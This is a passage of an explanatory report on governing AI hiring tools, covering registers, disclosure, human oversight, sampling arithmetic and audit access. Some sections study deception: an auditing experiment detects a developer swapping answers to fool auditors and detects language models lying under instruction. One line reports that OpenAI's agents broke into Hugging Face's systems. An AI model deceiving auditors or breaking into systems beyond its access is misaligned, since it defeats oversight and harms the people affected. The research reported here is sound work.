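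Local Law 35 is compulsory, but an agency that leaves out a tool is unlikely to be caught, so the register has much the same weakness as a voluntary one. New York State has had a similar problem. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou (2026) found that only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public.

The obvious remedy is to compare the register with records that agencies keep for other reasons, such as contracts and payments to software vendors. If the parks department bought the CV tool, there would be an invoice whether or not anyone filled in the form. A new city Office of Algorithmic Accountability could make the comparison. It was due to open by June 2026 and had six budgeted positions that summer, but City Hall had announced nothing further.

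### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling rules cover telling people that AI produced a piece of content, which is separate from telling them that AI made a decision about them. The EU's code of practice on labelling, finalised in June 2026, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules. One section covers how companies that provide generative AI mark content, and the other covers visible labels on deepfakes and some text. By 18 November, the code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) explains that regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

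According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the grace period for older generative systems ended on 2 December 2026, and a provider whose output lacks a machine-readable mark now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The technical standards for marking are still unfinished, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

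Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a detector can find a hidden mark but a reader cannot. Even with a detector, a job applicant would learn at most that AI wrote her rejection letter.

### Does disclosure discipline firms or burden readers?

People who favour disclosure argue that firms behave better when others can see what they do. A vendor that has to publish error rates for women and men has a reason to reduce the gap before a customer asks about it. Published claims can also be used in court if they turn out to be false. The Transparency Index offers some evidence that scrutiny at least produces more disclosure. In its 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

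But companies have found that pressure easy to resist. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 and only seven in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency. A company facing copyright lawsuits also has good reason to keep quiet about its training data, and publishing a model's risks may invite more lawsuits.

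Critics answer that disclosure shifts the work of finding problems from the firm to the person affected. A job applicant has to read the notice, suspect a problem, request the reasons for the decision and work out whether they are true, perhaps for each of fifty applications. If every large employer in her field uses a similar tool, she can't avoid such tools by applying to another one. The firm can still cite the notice as proof that it informed her.

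Specialists and software can do some of the reading for her. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns AI companies' model cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information on six companies. On average, it found material their own team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed material the team had found on eight. Experts still had to discard its irrelevant finds, and the whole index took a year to produce, which is longer than anyone is likely to spend on one employer's CV tool.

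The critics' argument holds for applicants but is weaker for professional buyers and regulators. An employer can test a vendor's error rates on its own applications and refuse to renew the contract. A software firm can switch to another model, and a regulator can demand the file and impose a fine. Disclosure is most likely to change a firm's behaviour when the reader can check the claim and penalise the firm if it is false. Much of New York's hiring law and Colorado's new act concerns notices for applicants, who can do neither. Those notices are worth having because applicants can't challenge a tool they don't know about, but requiring vendors to give every employer error rates by group would probably achieve more.

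## What must a human overseer be able to do, and do overseers catch errors?

Unlike rejected applicants, recruiters who use the CV tool can compare its scores with the applications and change the result. Rules on human oversight depend on recruiters doing both. In experiments, people in their position often repeat a tool's bias, though how much seems to depend on how the employer designs the recruiter's job.

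### Three ways to arrange oversight

An employer can ask a person to approve every decision, to monitor the tool and step in when something goes wrong, or to set limits in advance and review the totals. Approval is commonly called "human-in-the-loop" and monitoring "human-on-the-loop" (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*).

| Arrangement | In the CV example | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
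|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A recruiter reads every application and confirms or changes the tool's verdict | A CV that the software misread | Patterns across many applicants |
| Monitoring and stepping in | The tool rejects people by itself, and a recruiter watches the figures and can pause it | A pass rate that halves overnight | Faults that were there from the start |
| Setting limits and reviewing totals | The employer bars the tool from rejecting anyone who holds a required licence, and compares selection rates every month | A penalty for career gaps | Single mistakes |

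A recruiter who approves decisions one at a time would probably never notice that the software penalizes career gaps, because each rejection looks defensible by itself. Someone who reads the monthly totals could spot the penalty but would not learn that the software had misread one applicant's dates. Most employers will therefore need both kinds of review.

### What an overseer needs

None of these arrangements works unless the overseer has information, competence, time, authority and a way to refuse or stop.

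The information has to include the application itself, the tool's known weaknesses and the people it rejected, not only its top thirty names.

A competent overseer knows what the job requires and how the tool tends to fail. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) held interviews and workshops with 13 human resources and banking professionals. The participants wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also worried that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, which makes it hard for overseers to improve.

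It is easy to underestimate how much time human review takes. If 1,000 people apply and a careful reading takes four minutes, the recruiter needs about 67 hours. An employer that sets aside one eight-hour day has allowed about 29 seconds per application.

Recruiters also need the authority to overrule the tool without asking permission or harming their own performance figures. The professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Finally, recruiters need a button that restores a rejected applicant, a switch that pauses the tool, and another way to process applications while it is paused, because few recruiters will dare to pause it if that stops all hiring.

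The employer controls most of these conditions. A vendor can put a warning on the recruiter's screen but can't give the recruiter more than 29 seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act gives the duty about automation bias to the vendor, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Psychologists trace the bias to personal motivation and the organisation of work as well as to a system's design.

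### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of oversight:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily after the fact.
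3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The system also treats only adults without severe acne, and it can prescribe only topical treatments from a preapproved list. These fixed limits may protect patients more than the weekly sample does, because they apply to every prescription.

It makes sense to supervise a new system closely at first and less closely as evidence builds up, especially because close supervision is expensive. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the pilot's service starts at $4.99 a month, which doesn't pay for much of a physician's time. But reaching a certain number of patients is a poor reason to reduce supervision if the results so far are bad.

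In a pilot by another company, Legion Health, each reduction in physician review depends on results. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before the system sends anything, and the pilot advances only if they agree with the system on more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99% before the pilot moves to monthly random samples. This is a better design, although a weak system could still get through. The first test allows up to four disagreements, so a system with which physicians disagree 3% of the time in the long run would pass it about one time in eight.

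Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. The rest could be mistakes, or cases in which two good doctors would choose different treatments. In the State of Utah's early data on Doctronic, a system that renews existing prescriptions, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Even this comparison doesn't rule out errors that doctors and the AI share.

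According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician in Doctronic's pilot checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the pilot in April 2026, and the board wanted the state to suspend it. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This addresses concerns about the first stage, but not about the random checks that follow. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous". How much that matters depends on which errors can be caught by reviewing a sample.

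### What a sample catches

If a system has an error rate *e* and a reviewer checks *n* random cases, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If a system errs in 2% of cases, a random sample of 50 cases has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of including at least one error. In more than a third of such samples, the reviewer would find nothing wrong. Raising the chance to 95% takes 149 cases.

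A sample with no errors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer finds no errors in 50 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because a system with that error rate would produce an error-free sample one time in twenty.

Sampling also does little for the people outside the sample. Suppose a system handles prescriptions for 1,000 patients a week and gets 20 of them wrong. A sample of 50 will contain one of those errors on average. The other 19 patients keep the wrong prescription unless the first error prompts the reviewer to look for more.

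Random samples are particularly bad at finding errors that are concentrated in a small group. If all 20 errors affect the same 100 patients, perhaps because their skin looks different from the skin in the training images, the error rate in that group is 20%. But the sample will include only about five of these patients, and a single error among them will look like chance. If the reviewer instead draws all 50 cases from that group, about ten will be wrong. An employer can do the same with the CV tool by sampling heavily from rejected applicants with career gaps.

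These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who misses half of them has only a 40% chance of finding one in the 50 cases.

### Do overseers correct a biased tool?

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist racially biased hiring advice. The researchers recruited US residents online and analysed 1,526 screening scenarios completed by 528 people. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers matched these four for quality and added a plainly unqualified fifth to check that participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and cultural groups signalled their race.

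Each participant was meant to complete four scenarios, one without advice and three with simulated AI advice that was even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred White candidates, then copied or reversed that preference.

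Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group by two to one. The table gives the estimated share of choices that favoured White candidates.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
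| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. When it was moderately biased, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did.

Distrusting the advice gave participants little protection. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs still cut the chance of favouring those candidates by about 45 points. Participants who considered the advice unimportant largely ignored severe bias that fitted common stereotypes, which moved their choices by 4 points on average, but severe bias that went against stereotypes moved their choices by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that stereotypical bias is more obvious, so people who look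 out for it may miss other kinds.

The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice changes people's choices, but weaker evidence that they overlook mistakes. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing someone worse. The participants were also not practising recruiters with a stake in the result. But real recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates. If the tool always favours the same group in these cases, a recruiter can reproduce its bias over hundreds of vacancies without any single decision looking wrong.

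Professionals seem to be less obedient. Gaudeul and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 volunteers did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose between pairs of these volunteers, as if hiring or lending to them, and earned more if the person they picked did well.

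About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

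The professionals often overrode both models. Even when a model rated one candidate two grades above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The generic model still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

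Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. Their results probably differ from those of Wilson and colleagues because the tasks differed. Wilson's participants had four matched candidates and a deadline, while the professionals in Gaudeul's study could see differences in age, education, income and interview scores, and had opinions about them. People may rely on advice most when they have no other basis for choosing. A biased tool still shifted the results in both experiments. Frequent overrides don't prove that people are removing a tool's bias, because they may be overriding the wrong recommendations.

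Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, an AI system suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could use or ignore the list, and could also search the CV database themselves. The search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, much as in an impact ratio.

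| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone, taking the top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from the list only | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from their own searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who picked from the AI's list narrowed the gender gap, and they narrowed it further when they searched for candidates themselves. This supports giving overseers a way to look beyond what the tool offers.

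The finding that people and AI did best together is less secure, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the job's difficulty and industry. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters ignored it. The AI's suggestions alone therefore differed by about 0.03 between the two sets of jobs, nearly as large as the 0.04 advantage of combining people and AI. The study also doesn't establish whether the women and men were equally suitable, so a ratio closer to 1 doesn't prove that recruiters corrected mistakes.

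Another approach is to show overseers how biased the tool is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole, using profiles adapted from real criminal records. Participants decided alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated the advice, made it right as often as wrong, and generated the charts at random. The gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and White candidates averaged 27 points without advice, 17 with advice, and 11 with both advice and the chart.

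Chance alone could produce that improvement. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a gap based on fewer decisions tends to be larger by luck. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, as these participants were, the expected gap with *m* decisions per racial group is roughly

0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *m*)

This gives 28 points for 8 decisions, 20 for 16 and 14 for 32. Daish and colleagues say they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand, but that result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic.

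Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, which is not a significant difference. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants found the version with the chart harder to use. The experiment gives employers little reason to expect a bias warning on the recruiter's screen to help much.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green cites evidence that people are bad at the oversight that policies expect of them. If so, Green argues, requiring a human reviewer creates a false sense of security. A public body can justify using a flawed tool by saying that someone will check it, and when the tool does harm, the vendor and the public body can both avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer.

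Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the tool. Green was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to a vendor that tells employers "the recruiter always decides" when the recruiter has 29 seconds per application.

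One reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. An employer could have recruiters record their own view before they see the score, or let them search the rejected applications, as Jobindex's recruiters search the database. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias, which would give vendors more guidance than a duty to make overseers "aware".

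There is less evidence that training helps. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, before they screened CVs. They appeared to be up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI. This is known as "falling asleep at the wheel", and it may happen because a better tool gives overseers less reason to pay attention.

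Oversight may also have benefits other than accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in fairness, as well as freedom from discrimination. A rejected applicant may value being able to explain a career gap to a person, even if that person's decisions are no more accurate than the tool's. But explaining it does little for the applicant if the person can't change the result.

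Gaudeul and colleagues take a position close to Green's. They want organisations to stop relying on individual overseers and build a system around them, with clear rules for overrides and regular checks of the results for bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

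Green argues persuasively against rules that require only a person's presence, but less convincingly against human review in general, since recruiters at Jobindex improved on the AI's list. Green's demand for evidence could apply to private employers too. Before an employer counts its recruiters as a safeguard, it should have to show that they catch errors.

### Which records show that oversight is real?

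The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the tool's decisions that the overseer changes. It is also easy to misread. Suppose three recruiters each review 1,000 decisions and override 30 of them:

| Recruiter | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| C | 25 | 1 | 29 | 53 |

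All three have an override rate of 3%. Recruiter A is excellent, B approves most of a bad tool's mistakes, and C more than doubles the number of errors. The general formula is

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the recruiter catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions the recruiter wrongly changes. A low rate could mean that the tool is good or that the recruiter isn't looking. The employer needs separate evidence for each of the three quantities.

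An employer can measure how many errors a recruiter catches by adding invented applications with wrong scores to the queue. One might come from a strong candidate who scored low because the software misread a date. The recruiter should know that such tests happen but not which applications are invented. If a recruiter catches 15 of 20 errors, the catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so a useful test needs more than a few cases. Some tests should also check whether recruiters notice patterns, such as a batch in which the tool has marked down everyone with a career gap.

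To estimate the tool's error rate, the employer can have a second recruiter rate a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores. The estimate is only as good as the second recruiter's judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier make a similar point about enforcing the law, that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Having two recruiters rate the same applications at least shows how often they disagree with each other. Utah used this kind of comparison for Doctronic.

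An employer can use the outcomes of overrides to check whether recruiters change the right decisions. If applicants the recruiter restored do as well at interview as those the tool selected, the overrides are probably useful. Applicants the recruiter rejected against the tool's advice have no interview results, so the employer would have to interview a few of them anyway. The employer should also calculate the impact ratio before and after the recruiter's changes. If the ratio gets worse, the recruiter is adding bias, as people like the professionals who overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences might.

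The time spent on a case can show that a review didn't happen, but it can't show that one did. A recruiter can't read a CV in two seconds, but one who spends ten minutes on an application might be considering it carefully or talking on the phone. Time records are more informative when the log also shows whether the recruiter opened the application.

If the override rate falls from 8% to 1% over a year, the vendor may have improved the tool or the recruiters may have stopped checking. If recruiters still catch planted errors at the same rate, that suggests the tool improved.

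### Software that acts faster than people can review

An AI agent is software that carries out a series of actions by itself, often completing many in the time a person needs to read about one. Nobody can approve every step at that speed, and someone watching a log will often see a mistake only after it has taken effect. Kaya and Bogers mention collision detection as an older example of a system too fast for people to take part in.

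Oversight then has to rely mostly on limits set in advance. An employer can restrict which systems a recruiting agent can reach, cap the number of messages it sends in an hour, and have it stop automatically if rejections rise sharply. It can also require approval for actions that are hard to undo. For example, an agent might draft 1,000 rejections overnight but be unable to send them until a recruiter has looked at the totals and a sample. Approval requests should be rare, because a recruiter who gets 300 of them a day will probably start approving them without reading.

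## What can an auditor learn without seeing inside the model?

An outside auditor of the CV tool can usually submit applications and read the scores, but can't inspect the language model behind them. With queries alone, the auditor can measure a gap between women's and men's scores, but can't establish that the vendor's answers are genuine or learn what recruiters do with the scores.

### The dispute over access

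Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor who only sends queries can find failures but can't rule them out. Suppose the CV tool rejects everyone who attended a certain women's college, and one application in 2,000 mentions that college. An auditor who submits 300 randomly chosen applications has a 14% chance (1 − 0.9995^300) of including at least one that mentions it.

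Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as a filter between the model and the user. And a vendor that knows the test can adjust its model to pass without fixing the flaw.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue that an auditor needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model. They consider training data and training methods weaker evidence, because the same data can produce many different models, some fairer than others, and only the trained model shows how the system behaves. They compare querying the model to crash-testing a car, and reading its weights to inspecting every component as well. Black-box tests work on any model design, so the auditor doesn't need a new test whenever the vendor redesigns its model. But they accept that outputs can't reveal what the developers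 intended, which much of US law considers when assigning blame.

AI companies mostly object to deeper access on grounds of secrecy. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. One person familiar with past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that these secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The talks concerned the safety of the most advanced models, not bias in hiring, but the vendor of a CV tool could raise the same objection.

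Companies can reasonably fear that auditors who see inside a model will leak trade secrets, but Casper and colleagues point out that companies already run this risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They also describe a compromise in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and the company runs those tests on the real one.

Working inside a company's offices doesn't guarantee useful access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they had seven agreed questions, OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and they lacked even black-box access to the main model involved because they could not query it.

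### Comparing access with queries and computing power

That paper, which Goyal, Cen and Ho published in November 2026, is mainly an experiment measuring how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power.

The researchers trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. Each probe receives some queries and whatever information the audited model provides about them, and learns from examples whose correct answers the researchers already know. They trained probes with many combinations of the three resources and tested them on new examples.

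The researchers increased the probe's access in steps, starting with only the model's decision or reply. They then added the numbers behind that output, such as a raw score. Next they added the model's hidden layers, which are successive stages of its internal calculation, beginning with those nearest the output. They measured computing power by the size of the probe.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
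|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first hidden layer revealed |

In the first task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap between two groups. The researchers scored it by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true gap. If the true gap is 0.12 and the probe's estimate is 0.17, the error is 0.05.

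For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. The difficulty is having too few outputs, and reading the hidden layers doesn't make the sample larger. With selection rates near one half, even 100 queries split evenly between the groups leave a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the gap.

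An auditor who can send thousands of queries would probably gain even less from access to the model's hidden layers. With 100 queries, the large probes were already quite accurate using only the model's decisions.

**Detecting manipulated answers.** In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input. For example, a dishonest CV-screening vendor might receive a test application with a career gap and return the model's decision on a similar application without one. To make the false answers plausible, the researchers took each one from the nearest input for which the model had given the opposite answer with similar confidence.

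The measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. A "yes" looks the same whichever application produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps some information about the application that later layers lose. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that includes the smallest probes and samples.

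The possibility that a developer swaps the answers an auditor receives weakens one of the arguments for black-box audits. Cen and Alur wrote that the results of these audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the answers come from the system in use. A developer that swaps the answers could also try to invent matching internal values, though faking several consistent layers is harder than changing a "no" to a "yes".

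**Detecting lies.** The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had separate instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

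Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could make up for some of the missing access. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, probes averaged 0.90, almost as good as the 0.92 they reached with one layer and 100 conversations. With one layer and 3,000 conversations, they reached 0.98.

Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that gives every auditor the same access would not produce equally good audits.

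The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where models under pressure gave a different answer than in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie rather than signs of lying in general.

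If an auditor used such a detector on the reasons a language model gives for rejecting an applicant, it could easily miss false ones, because the model probably wouldn't have been instructed to lie. A company selling the detector could still truthfully advertise the 0.99 figure.

### How far these results apply

The three tasks suggest that access to a model's internals helps most when its outputs lack the information the auditor needs. That is plausible, but the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for a CV tool. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny models trained on synthetic data. They took five numbers as input, one of which stated the person's group. A language model that reads a CV has to infer the applicant's group from names, colleges and hobbies.

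The probes were also built with information that no real auditor has. For the first task, the researchers trained them on 1,155 similar models whose true gaps were known. The headline comparisons for that task use the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, chosen by their results on the test data. An auditor couldn't choose this way without already knowing the right answer. However, a different audit method might learn more from the same resources. Goyal and colleagues mention logs and internal documents as possible additions to the experiment but did not test them.

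The first task also required the auditor to know which groups to compare and which inputs to send. Much of the case for looking inside a model is that it might reveal biases nobody has thought to test for.

### A bias test on the model's internals

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the gender signal inside a model without changing the text it read. One of their tests used 1,000 real profiles of German loan applicants, and the model had to rate each applicant as a good or bad credit risk. The test has four steps:

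1. Give the model many sentences that describe people in stereotypically feminine or masculine terms, and record its intermediate values.
2. Calculate the direction in which those values move as the text becomes more feminine. This direction is the steering vector.
3. Give the model a loan application that doesn't state the applicant's gender. At one layer, remove any gender signal the model has inferred, then add a chosen amount of the steering vector.
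4. Repeat with different amounts, and measure how the predicted chance of bad credit changes.

In symbols, the third step replaces the layer's values *h* with

*h*′ = (*h* − *ρv̂*) + *λv*

where *v* is the steering vector, *v̂* is the same vector scaled to length one, and *ρ* is how far *h* already leans in that direction. The researchers vary *λ* from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of a line fitted to the results. If gender plays no part in the model's decision, the line is flat.

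They compared this with a standard black-box test that changed only the gender stated in the application. They then tried a second black-box test that replaced the stated gender with a first name. A negative score in the table means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

| Model | Internals, first vector | Internals, second vector | Stated gender | Most strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
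| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, an auditor who changed only the stated gender would have found a difference of less than one percentage point and might have cleared the model. The test of the model's internals suggested a much larger bias against men. The comparison is rough because a slope and a difference between two groups are not quite the same quantity, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

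Using names closed most of the gap between the black-box score and the score from internals for Llama-3.1-8B. For Fin-Llama3-8B, a model adapted for finance, names reversed the direction of the black-box result and brought it closer to the score from internals. For Ministral-8B, names produced a larger score than either steering vector, and for Qwen2.5-7B there was little gap to close. The black-box test that missed the bias was weak. An auditor who used names, as paired tests of hiring usually do, would have found much of the bias that the steering vectors revealed.

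The result of a name test can depend heavily on which names are used. Llama-3.1-8B's score moved closer to zero, from −4.26 to −1.26, when the researchers admitted slightly less gendered names. Names used by only one sex may be unusual in other ways, such as ethnic origin, so part of the −4.26 may have nothing to do with gender. Adding names also changed how much the models relied on other details, such as employment history, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering changed this by no more than 0.01, so it isolates gender better.

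However, steering can give unstable results. In another test, models decided whether to convict a defendant from a short transcript of the defendant's speech. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal work, one steering vector for race gave a score of about 20 points towards convicting Black defendants, and a second gave less than 5. Cyberey and colleagues think the scores differed because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales. The black-box tests did worse, since they disagreed even on the direction of the bias. A Black dialect raised Saul-7B's conviction rate by 2.9 points, while stating that the defendant was Black lowered it by 14.7.

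The method assumes that a model represents gender or race as a single direction, which may be too simple. It also doesn't identify the words in an application that trigger the bias. In real use, the model reads applicants' CVs without anyone adjusting its internal values. A high steering score is therefore a good reason to look for real applications that produce the same effect, but it doesn't prove that any applicant has been harmed. The models tested were small, and the researchers could inspect them only because the developers had published the weights. A company that builds a CV tool on a closed model could not run this test without the model provider's help.

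### Which question needs which access

The table matches some questions about the CV tool with the access an auditor would need to answer them.

| Control | Question | Access needed | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Does a career gap lower the score of an otherwise identical application? | Outputs | Submit paired applications |
| Bias | Do fewer women than men reach the recruiter? | Logs | Calculate selection rates from the employer's records |
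| Bias | Does the penalty come from the software firm's instructions? | Documents and outputs | Read the instructions, then rerun the pairs without them |
| Bias | Does the model react to signals of gender that nobody has tested? | Internals, then outputs | Steer the model, then look for applications with the same effect |
| Transparency | Does the notice to applicants list the right factors? | Outputs | Change one factor at a time and resubmit |
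| Transparency | Did applicants receive the notice in time? | Logs | Compare the dates |
| Transparency | Did the vendor leave out bad test results? | Documents | Compare the published results with the full test records |
| Transparency | Did the stated reason affect the score? | Outputs | Change the fact behind the reason and resubmit |
| Oversight | Can a recruiter restore a rejected applicant? | The working product | Try it |
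| Oversight | Do recruiters catch the tool's mistakes? | Logs | Plant applications with wrong scores and check the overrides |
| All three | Does the auditor get the same answers as real users? | More than yes-or-no outputs | Compare the answers with logs or genuine internals |

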